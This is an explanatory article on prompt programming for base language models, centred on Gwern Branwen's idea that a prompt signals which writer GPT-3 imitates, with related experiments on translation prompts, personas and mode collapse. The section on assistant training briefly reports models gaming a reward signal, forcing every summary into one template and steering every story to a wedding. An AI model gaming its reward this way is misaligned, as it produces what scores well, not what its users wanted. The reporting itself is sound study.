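# Prompt programming: Gwern Branwen's view that a prompt selects which writer GPT-3 imitates

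## GPT-3 and the idea of the prompt as a program

Prompt programming is the practice of getting a language model to do a task by writing text for it to continue, without changing the model. The essayist Gwern Branwen described it in 2020 as a new kind of programming, after experimenting with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had announced that May. His practical advice relied on the idea that the model uses a prompt as evidence of who wrote it. His account of prompting as programming also included an argument about what a failed prompt proves, which critics disputed within weeks.

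### How a model continues a text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text it computes a probability for each token that might come next; GPT-3 had about 50,000 to choose from. A sampling program picks one, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. The probabilities of the single steps, multiplied together, give the probability of a whole text:

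P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A prompt is the opening run of tokens, which a person writes and on which every later probability depends.

The continuation also depends on how the program picks each word. The program raises each word's probability to the power 1/T, where T is a setting called temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. If the model gives one word 60% and another 40%, a temperature of 1 leaves those probabilities unchanged and a temperature of 0.5 moves them to about 69% and 31%. At 0 the program always picks the most likely word, so the same prompt gives the same continuation every time. Gwern recommended a high temperature for fiction and a low one for questions with a right answer. OpenAI's interface also had a "best of" option, which generated several continuations and kept the one with the highest total probability.

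The GPT-3 that Gwern used was a base model, trained only to predict the next token of existing text. Today's chat assistants begin as base models, and their developers then train them further to answer questions as an assistant would. A base model given a question may answer it, add more questions, or turn it into a joke, because all of these follow questions in text that people have written.

Researchers had usually adapted such a model to a task by fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training, by training it further on thousands of labelled examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) left the model's 175 billion weights unchanged and put the task in the prompt. A zero-shot prompt only describes the task. A few-shot prompt adds as many solved examples as fit in the 2,048 tokens GPT-3 could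 process at once, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with a few dozen. The last score was competitive with those of fine-tuned systems that also answered without looking anything up.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

Gwern Branwen is a pseudonymous researcher and writer. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel credits him as one of the first people to foresee the scaling of language models. In June 2020, Branwen used the trial version of OpenAI's API, an interface for sending prompts to GPT-3, to test the model on poems, parodies, puns and dialogue.

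Gwern put the results on a web page, "GPT-3 Creative Fiction", which MetaFilter users were discussing by 15 July in *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020). He kept revising the page for years. Its part on "Prompts as Programming" cites papers from 2021, and another part includes a translation that he dates to March 2025. A sentence on the page is therefore weak evidence of what he thought in 2020 unless other evidence dates it to that year.

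The case for a new kind of programming starts from a contrast with GPT-2, OpenAI's 1.5-billion-weight model from 2019. Gwern had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write poetry, and he thought the extra training both supplied knowledge that the smaller model lacked and kept it on the task. Without it, GPT-2 would produce a few lines of verse, then the marker that ends a document, then a news article about Donald Trump. GPT-3 drifted much less. Gwern had expected to need fine-tuning to get imitations of his own essays, but found that the line "A new essay by Gwern Branwen (gwern.net):" was enough. He estimated that he had to read 50 to 100 GPT-2 poems to find one worth keeping, compared with three to five from GPT-3 when the prompt was good. Nobody else scored the poems, but variation in one reader's judgment is unlikely to explain a tenfold gap.

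According to Gwern, a programmer writing ordinary software has to think through exactly how to do something, and one using deep learning has to collect data that embody the right answer. With GPT-3, the programmer has to describe what they want. When a plain request fails, he suggests imagining that a person has already written the desired text and giving GPT-3 its first few sentences. For example, someone who wants a simple summary might introduce the passage with "My second grader asked me what this passage means".

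GPT-3's weights stay fixed while it runs, but its behaviour changes completely from prompt to prompt because the network computes different intermediate numbers from each prompt, layer by layer, on the way to a prediction. Gwern called the weights a "compiler" and those temporary numbers the "real" GPT-3, a model made for one text and gone when the run ends. Whether the temporary numbers amount to learning a new task became a separate dispute, and Brown and colleagues had deliberately left the question open. Gwern's account is otherwise sound, but the compiler metaphor cannot explain why prompting worked so much better on GPT-3 than on GPT-2, which was the same type of network and also computed temporary numbers from its prompts.

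### How far the analogy holds

A prompt specifies behaviour, and people can debug it. OpenAI's interface could display the probability of each token. Gwern used this display to check whether the prompt itself was oddly improbable, to find where a continuation went wrong, and to see how much probability GPT-3 had given the right answer.

GPT-3 reliably got 34957 + 70764 wrong, and the displayed probabilities of its wrong answers were all low. Gwern suspected that the cause was the encoding, which cuts a long number into tokens that vary unpredictably from one number to the next. Commas guarantee tokens of at most three digits. With commas, a temperature of 0.15 and the best of 20 continuations, the model produced the correct answer, 105,721. He changed three things at once, so the example does not isolate the effect of the commas. But he also cites Matt Brockman, who tried thousands of sums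 and found that commas improved accuracy several-fold.

A prompt differs from a program in that no formal definition fixes what it does. A programming language's definition determines what a line of code does on any machine, but the only way to find out what a prompt does is to run it, and at any temperature above zero the result can differ between runs. Gwern warns that prompts do not transfer between models. A prompt may even stop working on the same product, since OpenAI ran GPT-3 on its own computers and could change it at any time. *Is Open AI Cooking the Books on GPT-3?* (2022) asks whether OpenAI had patched GPT-3's answers, because a question about a spurious correlation that had earlier drawn varied nonsense now drew the same sensible answer on every try.

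Gwern conceded much of this. He compared prompt programming to coaching "a superintelligent cat" that sometimes does the trick perfectly and sometimes rolls over and licks itself, so its owner knows that it can do the trick but won't. A programmer would call a sorting routine broken if it worked only on some days, but the cat's owner concludes from the successes that the cat has the ability. Gwern's reply to GPT-3's critics depends on the same inference.

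### What a failed prompt proves

On 17 July 2020 Gwern (2020) tweeted a reminder to GPT-3 users: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." The wording echoes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. "GPT-3 can do this" means that some prompt, with some settings, gets the model to do it, so one success proves the claim and no number of failures refutes it. Gwern added that in the overwhelming majority of cases where GPT-3 had "failed" him, he later found a prompt and settings that worked. Arram Sabeti, another early user, also argued that month, in the blog post *GPT-3*, that a failure proves only that the prompt did not work.

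The positive half of the slogan also needs care. Gwern compares testing GPT-3 to giving a child an IQ test, which is easy to fail on purpose but hard to ace by accident. Accidental success is unlikely when the task is to write a parody of Hemingway, but a random guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time. A thread on the forum LessWrong, *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, describes how casual users fool themselves by retrying until they get a good answer, trimming the rest and sharing the hits. A user who knows the answer and stops when GPT-3 gives it has supplied some of the knowledge. One participant replied that bad prompting distorts results far more than cherry-picking does, because at temperature 0 an unlucky prompt returns the same wrong answer every time, even where other settings would nearly always find the right one. Another proposed addressing both problems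 by writing down the prompting method, having several people use it independently, and checking whether it beats chance.

The best-known dispute over a set of GPT-3 failures began in August 2020. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, critics of GPT-3 from New York University, could not get access to the model, so they tried their questions on AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a version of it. They dropped the questions that the game handled sensibly, and their colleague Douglas Summers-Stay then ran the rest on GPT-3 itself. Gwern's page presents this as a cautionary tale because the critics had looked for failures using a game built for fun, and GPT-3 solved half of the questions the game had failed.

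The count is roughly right. Marcus and Davis, in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, list 157 runs, with 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. But they call these numbers "essentially meaningless", with good reason, since they had designed the questions to be hard, had already discarded those that AI Dungeon got right, and included near-duplicates in the list. The failures they published were GPT-3's own, though Gwern's account can give the impression that they were AI Dungeon's.

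The individual runs are more informative than the totals because Summers-Stay ran nearly every question at two temperature settings. In one story, a dining table is too wide for a doorway. At temperature 0, GPT-3 had someone saw the door in half, but at 0.7 it sensibly had someone take the table apart. In another, a sack of potatoes sits on top of the flour that a baker needs. GPT-3 continued this story sensibly at temperature 0, but at 0.7 it had the baker discover that someone had stolen the butter. A single failure was therefore poor evidence that GPT-3 lacked an ability, and no setting would have made it dependable.

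Marcus and Davis anticipated the objection that a better prompt would fix GPT-3's mistakes. In another of their stories, "you" add a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drink it, and GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis (2020) report in *GPT-3, Bloviator* that a longer prompt, which turned the story into a quiz about dangerous mixtures, produced the right answer, that the drink is safe. The quiz had only two options, so this success is weak evidence too. They objected that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. They also denied that the success showed knowledge, since in their view GPT-3 learned how words go together and nothing about the world. Marcus later held to this position in a passage quoted in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, where he grants that newer models are more likely to get any given example right but sees no reason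 to think that the underlying problem has gone.

The complaint is correct as a warning to users, because a person who needs the answer cannot keep rewording the question until the right answer appears. It also exposes a weakness in Gwern's slogan, which by itself could be used to excuse any failure, since there is always another prompt to try.

To guard against this, Gwern looks for four ordinary causes of failure before concluding that a language model cannot do a task: a context window too short for the material, a poor prompt, a token encoding that hides information the task depends on, and random sampling that spoils an answer the model had rated highly. He may still conclude that the model is at fault. GPT-3's tokens conceal how words are spelled and how they sound, so Gwern predicted that no clever prompt would make it rhyme fluently. Many users tried to prove him wrong and, by his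 account, failed miserably.

His parity test ruled out more of the possible excuses for GPT-3's failure. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) defines parity as the function that gives 0 for a string of binary digits with an even number of ones and 1 for every other string, so that 1101 gives 1. Changing any one digit flips the answer, so a rule of thumb based on part of the string is useless. Gwern gave GPT-3 solved examples and, instead of sampling answers, read off the probabilities of 0 and 1. They stayed almost exactly 50:50 however many examples he added. A wrong sampled answer may hide a right one that was nearly as probable, but these probabilities showed no hidden ability to solve the task. An answer on LessWrong to the question *How well can the GPT architecture solve the parity task?* reports the same even split with spaces between the digits, a change meant to rule out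 the encoding as the cause.

That left the prompt, and the same answer suggests that GPT-3 might manage parity if the examples wrote out each step of the computation. Another user soon reported almost succeeding with a notation for working through the digits in pairs. Gwern's result is therefore evidence against GPT-3 learning parity from bare examples and answering in one step, but not much evidence about prompts that spell out the procedure. Theory offers some explanation for the difficulty. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) starts from Michael Hahn's proof that, on tasks like parity, the predictions of transformers such as GPT-3 get closer to 50/50 as the strings get longer. It then demonstrates three ways around this limitation.

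## The prompt as evidence of who is writing

Gwern's way of repairing a bad prompt depends on author inference, the idea that a base model uses the prompt as a clue to who is writing and continues as the likely writer would. Millions of people wrote the text that GPT-3 learned from, and the first lines of a document help identify which of them wrote it. Gwern never set this idea out in one place, so readers have to piece it together from advice and remarks from different times.

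### Gwern's statements of the idea

Gwern recommends trying several prompts and working back from the completions to "what kind of text GPT-3 'thinks' a prompt came from". If someone asks how many eyes a horse has and GPT-3 starts a knock-knock joke, the prompt needs to change. He also suggests imagining that the prompt arrived in an email from a stranger, with no explanation. A person who couldn't tell whether it was a joke, a troll or spam should not expect GPT-3 to infer this from the same few words.

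When Branwen used GPT-3 to write literary parodies, it would begin a parody and then switch to one-line reviews of famous novels, or to fan fiction with self-indulgent prefaces. He fixed this by writing the first two or three sentences of an example parody himself, after which GPT-3 produced dozens. Author inference explains both the failure and the fix. The title of a famous novel appears above far more reviews than parodies, but a reviewer is unlikely to write the opening of a parody.

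Gwern had noticed the drift into reviews by 22 July 2020, when he tweeted that GPT-3 had "odd difficulty 'locating'" a well-known person he wanted it to imitate. When the prompt included a full title or the summary from Amazon, GPT-3 wrote bland, positive reviews, so he had to cut the prompt back. The summary presumably had this effect because it is good evidence that the document is an Amazon page.

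The prompt "A new essay by Gwern Branwen (gwern.net):" avoids the guesswork by naming the writer, and Branwen reports that the same trick worked for the essayists Scott Alexander and Paul Graham. He also says that typos in a prompt may make GPT-3 "infer the author is an idiot" and predict more idiotic text. This remark is about the person writing, while his earlier advice is mostly about the kind of text. It appears in a passage on AI Dungeon's training data, which a user exposed in May 2021, so it is not evidence of what he thought in 2020.

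He gave a more technical version in a later forum comment on interviews with AI researchers. One interviewee had described GPT-3 as a jumble of personalities, too incoherent to carry out a plan. Gwern accepted that GPT-3 was like a crowd of agents drawn from the internet, but thought a prompt could easily hold it to one of them. He wrote that GPT-3 "is inferring a latent variable", meaning a fact that the text depends on but does not state, in this case who is writing. He thought very little evidence would be enough to identify the writer. "Hitler says" or "Gwern says" comes to under 40 bits, or about four tokens, and 40 bits can pick one item out of a trillion.

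GPT-3's own completion of "Gwern says" was less impressive. It recommended the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky's collection of essays, but credited them to Scott Alexander. Gwern conceded that the model might not have identified him very precisely. His name seems to have narrowed the possible writers to people who write about roughly the same subjects as he does.

### The idea as a formula

Let w stand for a possible writer. The probability of the next piece of text is then a weighted average over all of them:

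P(next | prompt) = Σ_w P(w | prompt) × P(next | w, prompt)

The first factor is the probability that w wrote the prompt, and the second is the probability that w would continue it in a given way. A longer or more distinctive prompt changes the first factor by shifting probability toward the writers more likely to have produced it.

In this example, the question "How many eyes does a horse have?" could come from an answer key, a joke page or a forum. The numbers below are invented.

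| Source | Probability given the question | Chance of a right answer | Chance of the heading "Answer key, Biology 101" | Probability given heading and question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.974 |
| Joke page | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| Forum | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.0001 | 0.024 |

With the question alone, the chance of a right answer is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 52%. Adding the heading means multiplying each source's probability by its chance of carrying that heading, then rescaling the results to add up to one. This raises the answer key's probability to 97% and the chance of a right answer to 94%. The heading helps only by making the joke page and the forum unlikely, since it contains no information about horses. It can't raise the chance of a right answer above 95%, because the answer key is right only 95% of the time.

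The formula is a law of probability that holds for any way of sorting texts by source, so it can't show that GPT-3 stores anything like a list of writers. The empirical claim is that changing the evidence about who is writing will change what GPT-3 writes and how well it writes, even when the task stays the same.

### Writers, characters and programs

Gwern moves freely between kinds of text, authors and agents, but a prompt can specify one without specifying the others. A writer produces the words, and a character speaks some of them. A genre is a set of conventions that many writers share, and a document is a particular text, with its headings, prefaces and copyright notices. "Answer key, Biology 101" identifies a document but gives almost no information about its writer. When the parodies turned into reviews, GPT-3 was writing in the wrong genre, regardless of which author it was imitating.

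A novelist writing a stupid character is a harder case, because the novelist knows how many eyes a horse has but the character may say three. To keep such mistakes in the dialogue, a model has to track the character as well as the writer. If it inferred only the writer, the character would answer correctly, while simply matching errors would put mistakes in the narration too. Gwern's warning about typos is therefore too simple, since mistakes in dialogue need not mean that the author is ignorant or careless.

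Some text has no author. When a person types print(2 + 2) into a Python session, a program writes the 4. To predict the 4, a model has to follow Python's rules, no matter who is typing. Language models also produce text. According to janus, the pseudonymous researcher behind the later simulator thesis, GPT-3 sometimes infers that it is GPT-2 when its output starts to loop. This is an anecdote, but it fits the formula if w can be anything that produces text. An author is then the most familiar kind of w, and Gwern's advice about anthropomorphizing prompts works best where a person did write the text.

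### Evidence from what models write next

Sabeti tested how a prompt's first line affects fiction. In *GPT-3* he kept an invented title and author, "They Come From The Earth" by John Vickersonik, and changed only the line above them. One version introduced the text as an award-winning short story and another simply as a short story. A third read "I wrote this short story plz enjoy:", and the fourth, which he expected to do worst, gave a source for the story. He collected five stories from each version. He left out four of the 24 runs because they produced something else, such as a copyright notice, but otherwise published the first results he got.

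The award-winning prompt produced a story in which a crowd gathers to see a ship "like pilgrims at an altar". The last prompt produced one about a girl named Katy, who finds cockroaches that live "undergound". Sabeti saw the ranking he had expected, with more spelling and grammar mistakes from the last prompt. But he was the only judge, and he knew which prompt had produced each story. The groups also overlap, as one "plz enjoy" story is a competent opening about invaders boring up through the Earth's crust. Still, the words "award winning" are not literary prose, so GPT-3 can't have got the pilgrim simile by copying the prompt's style.

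Code allows a stricter test because a computer can check whether it works. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied Codex, a family of GPT models that OpenAI had fine-tuned on public code. When the examples in the prompt contained subtle bugs, such as a loop that runs once too often or a one-character slip, Codex wrote worse code than it did after clean examples. Adding an instruction to write correct code helped only a little, and the gap between buggy and clean prompts was wider for larger models. Chen and colleagues had predicted this result because a system trained to continue text should complete "confused code with confused code" even if it could do better.

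The researchers also considered whether the model did worse on buggy prompts because they were unfamiliar. They thought this unlikely to matter much, because the training data contained plenty of bad code and they had chosen common kinds of bug. The trend with model size supports them. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out that larger models still wrote more correct code overall, even as the gap between their performance on buggy and clean prompts widened. If unfamiliarity were the whole problem, one would expect it to affect more capable models less.

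A bug can also make a completion fail without changing what the model infers about the programmer. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) tested four models on finishing a function whose first part contained a potential bug. On one set of problems, the share of first attempts that worked fell from 41–55% to 0.5–3.1%. But the most common completions were often the same as for clean code, and the finished function failed because the bug was still in it. Codex's case is better evidence for author inference because the bugs were in examples, which a model could have ignored without making its completion fail.

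### Evidence from naming the author

A model that uses the writer's identity should be able to tell writers apart. janus tested this on GPT-4-base by giving it one of Gwern's forum comments followed by the words "- comment by". The model assigned a probability of 84.6% to the token "gw" and 7.5% to "G". These nearly always continued as "gwern" and "Gwern", so it named the right author with a probability of about 92%. When given a comment that Beth Barnes, who works on evaluating AI models, had left on the same post, it assigned her name a probability of about 6%.

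The researcher Jacob Pfau, replying to janus, objected that Gwern is an especially easy case because he has more than 11,000 comments on LessWrong. A model that had learned only who posts most would often guess Gwern. As a rough check, janus's other figures put the "gw" token at about 2.4% after Barnes's comment, about 35 times less probable than after Gwern's. So the model did lean towards Gwern on that post whatever the text, but most of the 92% came from the comment. The difference was larger for Barnes, whose name was about 1,100 times more probable after her own comment than after Gwern's.

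Pfau's own test is better evidence about ordinary writers. He gave GPT-3 newly collected tweets from random accounts with over 10,000 followers, and the right name was among its top three guesses at least a tenth of the time. After he roughly adjusted for tweets that mentioned the writer's own name or organisation, his best estimate was still about 10%, which is far above chance with so many accounts to choose from.

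More recent tests ask assistants outright who wrote a text. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) concerns the practice of hiding authors' names from the scientists who judge their papers. Given a few candidates from closely related fields, human researchers picked the right author 11% of the time and language models 42%. Choosing from a short list is much easier than naming an author without one. Gwern's *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory* (2023), a bibliography that he was still updating in July 2026, also lists reports from 2025 and 2026 of models profiling or naming people, including an essay by Piper whose title says 150 words of text are enough. People are more likely to write up a correct guess than a wrong one, so these reports are weak evidence of how often models guess correctly.

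Most writers are not famous enough for a model to name, but it may still infer their traits. *Language Models Model Us* reports how well a GPT model guessed people's traits from their writing. The model got gender right 86% of the time, against 50% for a baseline built from population averages, and education right 79% of the time, against 56%. On sexuality it did worse than the baseline, with 67% against 93%. A commenter on the work was most impressed by a prompt that got GPT-3 to list famous authors an unknown writer resembled, though a reply noted that this would be hard to test at scale.

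A sceptic can accept all these results and still deny that the model represents an author. Writers differ in vocabulary, punctuation and subject matter, and *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) notes that other machine-learning methods also identify authors successfully. A program could identify a writer from features such as comma counts without having any idea of the person. Even if a model can name the writer, it may not use that knowledge when it continues the text.

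The Codex result is the best answer to the sceptic, because an off-by-one error is hardly a matter of style. A model that writes worse code after seeing one has responded to something about the programmer's competence. But it might have learned only that bugs tend to follow bugs. This pattern exists because careless programmers make more than one mistake, and a model can use it without representing the programmer. Inferring the author of a prompt is therefore a good way to predict what a base model will write, but these experiments don't show how the model produces that text.

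### What assistant training changed

Developers turn base models into assistants partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate answers, a second network learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the model towards answers with high predicted ratings. If a base model infers from the prompt who is writing and continues as that writer, RLHF should change which writer it continues as.

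Gwern argued that instruction tuning leaves GPT-3 only one writer to imitate. He was commenting on Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by janus that compared the base model davinci with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. The tuned model gave nearly the same evasive answer every time it was asked "are bugs real?", often with over 99% probability on each token. When asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its guesses fairly evenly, but text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97.

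On Gwern's account, a base model has to infer which of many agents wrote a text, but RLHF rewards it for being the same agent every time. In the formula, one w gets almost all the weight before the model reads the prompt. He described this agent as a clerk, good at following instructions but dull and evasive. The theory also accounts for an exception in the post, where text-davinci-002 gave much more varied random numbers when the prompt was a Python session. Python's output doesn't depend on who is using it, so training the model to be a clerk need not change how it predicts that output.

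But OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, and janus published a correction. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* includes OpenAI's later description of the method, which was ordinary fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that raters had given 7 out of 7. Some of those outputs may have come from RLHF models, so RLHF could have influenced the model indirectly. *Mysteries of mode collapse* does give two examples of models trained with RLHF. In one, a model trained too hard to score well with a summary-rating network put every summary into the same misspelled template. In the other, which the researcher Paul Christiano recalled, a model rewarded for positive sentiment steered every story towards a wedding party.

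OpenAI did train the next model, text-davinci-003, with RLHF, so it provided a direct test. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse* reports that the preference for 97 was gone, and that on some prompts the RLHF model's answers were more varied than the base model's. Gwern replied that measuring variety one token at a time is the wrong approach, because stories can differ in every sentence and still all end at a wedding. He had spent an evening on Japanese verse and got no usable poem from text-davinci-003, while text-davinci-002 easily varied its topics and forms. Both sides have some evidence, but neither result supports the claim that RLHF in particular leaves a single agent. Assistant training can narrow the range of writers a model will imitate, but so can fine-tuning without RLHF.

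Assistant training did not stop models from recognising writers. Gwern found that the assistant ChatGPT-4o could identify him from a new comment, as GPT-4-base could. But the assistant no longer seems to continue writing in the voice it has recognised.

This matters for the popular advice to begin a prompt with "You are an expert". For a base model, evidence that an expert is writing ought to improve the answers. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested 12 personas on six models that developers had already trained to follow instructions or to reason. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, accuracy was 71.6% with no persona, 68.0% with a minimal one and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, Mistral-7B correctly worked out the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice, but got it wrong when the prompt gave it a mathematician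 persona.

A "Safety Monitor" persona did raise the share of harmful requests that a model refused, from 53.2% to 70.9% on one test, and expert personas improved writing, role-play and information extraction. Hu and colleagues also cite earlier work with mixed results, including a 2024 study that found no reliable benefit across 162 roles and a 2025 study in which role-playing made reasoning worse. These models can clearly write in more than one manner, which counts against the strong form of Gwern's claim, but writing in a more expert manner did not make them more knowledgeable.

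Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona shifts a model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts. Author inference gives another reason not to expect a gain. An assistant's training already pushes it towards correct answers, so the word "expert" adds little evidence about how accurate the next answer should be. The phrase is also poor evidence by Gwern's email test, because experts' writing seldom begins with someone telling them they are experts. The models in Hu and colleagues' study included Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, which are far smaller than today's leading assistants, so the size of the loss may differ in those assistants.

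## Finding a task the model already knows

Gwern described the effect of the solved examples in a few-shot prompt as meta-learning. He thought GPT-3 works out the new task as it reads, so adding examples is a little like training the model. In February 2021, Reynolds and McDonell offered a rival explanation in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*. They called Gwern's page the most comprehensive survey of GPT-3's capabilities, but argued that GPT-3 often learns nothing from the examples. In their view, the examples mainly serve for task location, meaning they point the model to a task it already learned in training. If they are right, a prompt with no examples should work as well, provided it points to the task clearly.

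Brown and colleagues at OpenAI used "meta-learning" for both learning a task from scratch and recognising one from training, and they expected the balance to differ between tasks. They thought GPT-3 was most likely to be learning from scratch when it unscrambled words or used invented ones, but that it must have learned translation in training. Reynolds and McDonell had the time and money to test only one task, and they chose translation, which OpenAI already accepted was learned in training. But in OpenAI's tests GPT-3 translated French far better with examples than without, and it was unclear whether a better-worded prompt could make up the difference.

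### The French-to-English experiment

The test had GPT-3 translate French sentences from WMT'14, a standard collection for machine translation, into English, and scored the results with BLEU. BLEU measures what share of the single words, pairs, triples and four-word runs in a machine's translation also occur in a human one, takes the geometric mean of the four shares, and lowers the result if the translation is too short. An exact match scores 100. A good translation in different words can score badly, so BLEU is more useful for comparing prompts over many sentences than for judging one translation.

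OpenAI's zero-shot prompt was the question "What is the English translation of" followed by a French sentence. Its few-shot prompt instead listed French sentences, each followed by an equals sign and the English translation. Reynolds and McDonell reproduced both prompts and added two of their own. "Simple colon" put the label "French:" before the sentence and "English:" on the line after it. "Master translator" presented the sentence as a French phrase and continued, "The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English:". Reynolds and McDonell ran the prompts on Babbage and Curie, two smaller versions of GPT-3.

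| Prompt | Examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, reproduced | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's, reproduced | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| OpenAI's, reproduced | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple colon | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Simple colon | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Simple colon | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Master translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On Curie, replacing OpenAI's question with two labels, a prompt called "simple colon", added 14.6 points, more than the 9.2 points between OpenAI's zero-shot and ten-example prompts. The simple colon scores are the best evidence for task location because only the number of examples changes. Compared with no examples, ten added only 0.1 points on Curie and 0.6 on Babbage, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that more examples mean more training. One example lowered both scores by more than five points. Reynolds and McDonell read the outputs and found that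 GPT-3 treated the example as an earlier part of the same story, so content from the example appeared in the translation.

Many failures of OpenAI's zero-shot prompt were unrelated to how well GPT-3 knew French. Instead of translating, GPT-3 would write another French sentence, or a row of underscores as if for a student to fill in. Author inference explains the underscores well, since questions in that form often come from worksheets. Reynolds and McDonell predicted that, without such failures, a prompt with no examples would score about the same as one with 64, but they did not test this.

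The experiment covers one language pair in one direction and has no error bars, so gaps of a few tenths of a point are not meaningful. On Babbage, the simple colon prompt with no examples scored below OpenAI's ten-example prompt, though the master translator prompt scored above it. A bigger worry is that Reynolds and McDonell could not reproduce OpenAI's published one-example scores. Those were over 31 for the two models they took to be Babbage and Curie, but they got only 21.8 and 24.1, perhaps because OpenAI had changed the interface or used unpublished settings. None of their prompts matched OpenAI's published 64-example scores of 36.4 and 38.3.

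Reynolds and McDonell had also probably matched the models to the wrong published scores. They took Curie to be the GPT-3 with 13 billion weights and Babbage the one with 6.7 billion. EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, compared the models' results on four standard tests with OpenAI's published figures and put Curie near 6.7 billion and Babbage near 1.3 billion. A user in the forum thread *Model index for Researchers, are these descriptions correct?* quotes similar sizes from OpenAI's list. The correction helps Reynolds and McDonell's case because it makes 36.4 the right comparison for Curie. With two labels and no examples, Curie scored within about three points of what OpenAI got with 64 examples.

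The results give less support to the idea that a prompt should name an excellent writer. On Curie, the prompt describing a masterful translator did no better than two bare labels, although on Babbage it gained three points. The translator is also a character in the prompt, and a writer can call a character masterful without being able to translate.

### Ruling out the wrong continuations

Like Gwern, Reynolds and McDonell thought that GPT-3 spreads its probabilities over the ways that any person might continue a text. They called this a "superposition of authors". Because a prompt that fits the desired continuation may fit many others too, they concluded that a good prompt must also be inconsistent with the continuations its user doesn't want.

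Reynolds and McDonell's example is a French sentence that begins "Mon corps est un transformateur de soi" ("My body is a transformer of self"), under the heading "Translate French to English:". GPT-3's most common mistake is to add another French sentence, since nothing shows that the French has ended. A line break after the sentence makes English more likely, but a French passage can run over several lines. Changing the heading to "Translate this French sentence to English" helps because it mentions only one sentence. Quotation marks show where the sentence ends, unless it belongs to a passage of dialogue. The labels "French:" and "English:" work best, because a translation is the only reasonable thing to write after "English:". They give no scores for the intermediate prompts, so the ranking rests on their experience.

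The same reasoning explains why performance can drop with one example and recover with ten. A text with a single translated pair might be a story or a phrasebook, but after ten unrelated pairs, almost any writer would add an eleventh.

### Ways to specify a task

The most direct method is to name the task, either with a word such as "translate" or with a fuller description, such as a request to rephrase a paragraph for a second-grader. This doesn't explain how to do the task, so it works only if the model has already learned it. Examples are better when the task needs an unusual format or is hard to describe, and Reynolds and McDonell did not want people to stop using them.

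A prompt can also use a well-known character or situation in place of a long description. Someone who wants a moral question answered from a particular outlook can address it to Mahatma Gandhi or Ayn Rand. For patient explanations and honest correction, Reynolds and McDonell suggest writing a dialogue between a teacher and a student, because readers already expect a teacher to explain and correct. A direct request such as "point out if I'm wrong" may instead produce a comedy in which the user is always wrong and GPT-3's character grows exasperated.

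Reynolds and McDonell also wrote metaprompts, reusable text that leads the model to write the specific prompt itself. Their "Expert Generator" is a short science-fiction story with blanks. The narrator types a question into a machine that simulates whoever is most qualified to answer it, alive or dead, real or fictional. GPT-3 fills in a description of the expert and then a name, and the narrator puts the question to that person. When the question was how to ensure that artificial general intelligence is "aligned", roughly that it does what people want, GPT-3 filled in Elon Musk. The narrator, who had expected a philosopher or a computer scientist, is surprised. GPT-3 only has to supply a name that suits the story, which can be a famous businessman's rather than the best expert's.

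### Reasoning before the answer

GPT-3 does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so if the answer has to come first, all the reasoning must fit into one pass through the network. If GPT-3 writes out the steps first, later steps can use the results already in the text. Reynolds and McDonell therefore recommended phrases that delay the verdict, such as "Let's consider each of these answer choices". An early verdict spoils the method because the text that follows a stated opinion naturally defends it. To get a clear answer at the end, they had a program check after every token what probability GPT-3 assigned to the words "Thus, the correct answer is", and insert them when that probability peaked.

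Writing out steps doesn't guarantee that they are right. In one demonstration, GPT-3 had to find f(f(3)) for f(x) = x*x. Given the line "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", it correctly found that f(3) is 9, but then gave the answer as 27 instead of 81. The paper prints the wrong answer without comment.

Users had found the basic technique the year before. In his bibliography *NN Inner Monologue*, Gwern dates it to July 2020, when people using GPT-3 directly or through AI Dungeon noticed that it failed at simple multiplication but could often be led through a problem in a fictional dialogue where a character worked it out step by step. He says that EleutherAI and several academic groups later rediscovered the technique, under names such as "scratchpad" and "chain-of-thought". Gwern has a stake in this history, since his own page had publicised the dialogues, but Reynolds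 and McDonell also cite 2020 examples, by Zachary Robertson and a Twitter user called KaryoKleptid, in which a person guided GPT-3 through the problem. Reynolds and McDonell's contribution was to look for general phrases that would start the reasoning without a person's guidance.

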